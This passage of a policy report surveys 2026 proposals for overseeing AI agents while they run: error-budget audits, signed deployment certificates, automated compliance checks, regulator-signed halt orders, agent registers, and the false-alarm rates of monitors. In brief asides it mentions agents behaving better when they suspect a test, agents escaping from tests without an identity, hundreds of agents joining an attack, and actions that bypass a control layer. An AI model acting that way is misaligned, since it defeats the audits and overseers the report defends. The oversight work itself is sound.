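The third method limits the share of certificates that are wrong but does not try to prevent every wrong one. In the simulation, about 3 percent were wrong. Such a limit is probably adequate for invoices, but a regulator should not accept it for a system that could kill someone.

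deVadoss would draw the audit sample secretly from live work, so an agent that behaves better when it suspects a test would gain nothing. This depends on an independent person being able to judge each result afterwards. For a matched invoice that is simple. For the agent that allocates housing assistance, there may be no agreed answer to compare with.

An average can also hide serious unfairness. Suppose software that sorts job applications has a failure rate of 2 percent for most applicants but 15 percent for a group that makes up 1 percent of the total. The software would still pass an audit of 400 applications 85 percent of the time. To give a reliable guarantee for that group, an auditor who sampled all applicants in proportion would need about 31,200 applications. Sampling the group separately would require only about 312 of its members, but the auditor would have to know who they were.

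The basic model also gives every failure the same weight, so a misfiled invoice counts as much as a million-dollar theft. Error budgets therefore suit frequent, fairly small mistakes. Blocking the action or requiring approval is better for rare disasters.

deVadoss contrasts the proposal with the EU AI Act, whose monitoring duties do not state how confident anyone should be in a system's compliance or for how long. The Act does limit how long an outside assessor's certificate lasts, but not a self-assessment like the one for the job-application sorter. All of deVadoss's results come from simulations without a real AI model.

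### A licence that software can read

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a certificate for each use of an AI system in a particular place and for a specific purpose. The system would receive scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. It would have to reach the minimum on every score, so high accuracy could not make up for a missing off switch. The certificate would be digitally signed and would expire, and an authority could revoke it earlier. A hospital's software, for example, could check the certificate before letting the system run.

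Saparning defines the risk score as expected harm but approves a system only if the score is high enough, so the rule, read literally, favours dangerous systems. Presumably a high score is meant to indicate low risk. A regulator would also need an agreed way to measure something as broad as alignment before it could use the score to ban a product.

In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) turned requirements of the AI Act into 43 checks that software runs before and after a company updates its system. Where the Act asks for an "appropriate" level of robustness, the company must write down a number and justify it, so an auditor can at least dispute the choice.

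The checks were tested on two companies' systems, one of which was a financial advice chatbot that looked up answers in a collection of documents. The company had rebuilt the collection three times in six weeks, and the share of invented answers rose from 3.2 to 7.1 percent. Nobody had reassessed the chatbot, because the model itself was unchanged. The automated check detected the first rebuild by comparing fingerprints of the documents.

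For the chatbot, the checks found all eight problems that a manual audit had found, in 18 hours of work instead of 72. People spent 14 of the 18 hours judging what the software had flagged. This is useful evidence that automation can reduce the time needed to gather information. It provides little evidence on whether the thresholds are right, because Paul and Nandy measured compliance against their own reading of the Act.

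Under Saparning's proposal, a system would need a certificate to run. Paul and Nandy's checks produce evidence that an authority could use when deciding whether to let a system run. The authority could use the checks without requiring the certificate, and probably should, since only the checks have been tried.

| Proposal | What it would control | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Kaptein and colleagues | Each action, given the path so far | Concept and a description of a product, without experiments |
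| Racioppi | Tools and limits in a signed mandate | Design, with tests planned |
| Bhadane and colleagues | Approvals that go out of date | 42 scripted cases |
| Zheng and colleagues | Combinations of payments | Mathematical proofs, adapted payment data and one local software test |
| Uchibeke | Recipients and payment limits | About 146,000 runs in a simulated bank |
| Qin and colleagues | Robots' actions | 1,000 simulated trials |
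| deVadoss | Failure rate over a certificate's life | Simulations without an AI model |
| Paul and Nandy | Compliance before and after updates | Two companies' systems |
| Saparning | Permission to run in a given setting | Design only |

### What a public authority would need

A company could run all of these controls without any regulator seeing them. The law would have to add several things for a public authority to oversee agents as they run.

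Logs would need a standard format. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events but leaves most of the contents to the provider. A useful record would include at least the agent, the person responsible for it, the proposed action, the version of the rules, the decision and the outcome. Paul and Nandy label each record with the relevant article of the Act, which would let an inspector search thousands of records for those related to a particular duty. They also point to ETSI TS 104 008, a European technical specification for continuous auditing. The specification is a sensible starting point, but it does not define which changes to a language model should trigger a new assessment.

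The authority would also need a register of agents. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that organisations record each agent's purpose, risk class, owner and tools, with a fingerprint that changes whenever somebody alters the agent. A public register could use the same fields, but it should list deployments rather than every temporary copy, since about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face alone. It should probably start with agents that can spend money or change other people's systems. If those agents had to present a registered identity, the victim of an intrusion could find out whom to contact. An agent that had escaped from a test might not present one, but websites could stop unidentified agents from doing anything important.

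A register achieves little unless companies must connect their agents to a control layer. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that their controller cannot stop an action that bypasses it, for example through an old payment system. The requirement to connect would therefore have to cover every route by which an agent can take a listed action. People who run open-weight models on their own machines might ignore it, so it would be better for the bank or cloud service that receives their agents' requests to do the checking. deVadoss proposes enforcing certificates at such points, including app stores, payment networks and insurers.

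A regulator could order a halt through the same technical connection. In Racioppi's design, either a supervisor or the person who issued a mandate can revoke it, and the control layer blocks the agent if the layer's list of revocations is too old. If the law let a regulator sign revocations and required the list to refresh every minute, an order could take effect within about a minute, without waiting for the company to cooperate. An official should normally be able to withdraw a single permission, such as permission to make payments, much as California barred Waymo only from freeways. The law would also have to specify the grounds for a halt, how long it lasts and how the company can appeal.

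Someone has to be on duty at all hours to use this power. Staffing one desk day and night takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time employees once holidays and illness are included. Two desks would need ten people, equal to a quarter of the roughly 40 who work on AI safety at the EU's AI Office.

The authority's staff could not handle ordinary alerts. An agent that takes two million actions a day and triggers an alert once in 10,000 actions would produce 200 alerts daily. At ten minutes each, that is 33 hours of work a day for one company's agent. The company should therefore respond first, and the authority should receive only alerts that involve another organisation's systems or that the company has not resolved within a fixed time. The authority would also need engineers who could test whether the company was passing on the required alerts.

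### Delay and false alarms

Automatic checks add little delay. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) reports that decisions take millionths of a second, while an agent's action takes roughly a tenth of a second to several seconds. The system in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* takes under ten milliseconds, most of it spent passing messages between programs. Inspecting large amounts of data takes longer. Human approval is by far the slowest step, and a payment referred to a person at midnight may have to wait until morning.

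False alarms are a more serious problem. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites an experiment in which general monitoring rules flagged about 70 percent of attacks but also 29.3 percent of harmless runs. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, then in 100,000 runs the rules would catch about 70 of the 100 attacks and raise about 29,300 false alarms. Only about one alert in 420 would be real, and staff would soon stop taking the alerts seriously.

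For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.07 percent. Narrow rules, such as a list of permitted recipients, are much more likely to achieve this than a general search for suspicious behaviour. Vendors of monitors should publish the share of unsafe actions their product stops and the share of safe actions it wrongly stops. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) defines these as separate measures. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new rule at first only to record what it would have blocked, and enforcing it once the results look reasonable.

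Rules that ordinary software can check rarely cover the meaning of an action, such as whether an email is misleading. An AI judge can assess that, but the small models' answers in Dussert's trial often differed from the reference answers. Fixed rules should probably control payments and access, while AI judges only flag cases for people to review.

### People who approve too much

Referring every doubtful action to a person does not ensure that each one is judged carefully. Kaptein and colleagues warn that reviewers facing too many requests, with too much text and too little time, may approve them without real thought. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight but does not prevent such approvals.

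Paul and Nandy require advance approval only for actions that cannot be undone. The agent can take reversible actions at once, and a person reviews them later. Reviewers only sample the rest. The company with the chatbot checked 50 of 12,000 answers a day, but estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points can take a sample of about 385. Even light supervision of one chatbot could therefore occupy a reviewer for much of the week.

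*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a way to decide which cases people need to review. Experts grade a set of trial answers. The company then picks the rule that lets the AI handle the most cases alone while keeping errors among those cases below a set limit, such as 1 percent, at a stated confidence level. This uses people's time well as long as new cases resemble the trial cases, an assumption that also limits testing before release.

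### Privacy and cost

A complete log of an agent's work may contain customers' bank details, employees' messages and patients' records. Sending all of it to a regulator would create an attractive target for thieves and a tool for surveillance. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping the record of decisions widely available for audits but allowing access to the underlying content only for investigations. Racioppi would store fingerprints of sensitive details instead of the details, so that a company could later prove what a payment request contained without keeping a readable copy in the log.

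These measures weaken oversight a little. An authority that sees only decisions can count blocked payments but cannot tell whether an agent was rude to a customer or discriminated against an applicant. For most agents this is a reasonable trade-off, provided that investigators can get the content quickly when they have a specific reason to see it.

The control layer becomes a single point of failure, and Kaptein and colleagues argue that if it breaks down, agents under regulatory guarantees must stop. A purchasing department can manage without its agents for an afternoon, but a hospital would need a backup system and staff who still know how to do the work.

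Stopping an agent can also cost more than letting it make mistakes. In deVadoss's example, a faulty agent fails on 20 percent of tasks and the person replacing it fails on 1 percent. If each failure costs $100, the switch is worthwhile only if the person costs less than $19 more per task than the agent. A regulator that counted incidents and ignored the cost of the replacement would always favour stopping the agent. This reasoning works for late invoices but not for injuries, because the person harmed is usually not the one saving the money.

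### Who would hold the switch

Whoever controlled the certificates or halt orders would gain considerable power. Saparning presents this almost as a selling point, listing "regulatory lock-in" and "economic rents" among the effects once laws and insurers require the certificate. A company in that position could raise its prices or delay a competitor's approval. deVadoss acknowledges that under the error-budget proposal, cloud platforms and payment networks would in effect become the verifiers, and leaves open who would govern them.

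A government could also abuse the power to halt agents within a minute, for example by stopping an agent that a newspaper uses to search leaked documents. To limit such abuse, courts could review halt orders soon after they take effect, and the authority could be required to publish each order and let it lapse after a few days unless a judge extends it. An open certificate format with several competing certifiers would reduce the commercial danger, although certifiers may become lenient to win customers. The regulator would therefore need to recheck some certificates itself, using live records that neither the certifier nor the company selected.
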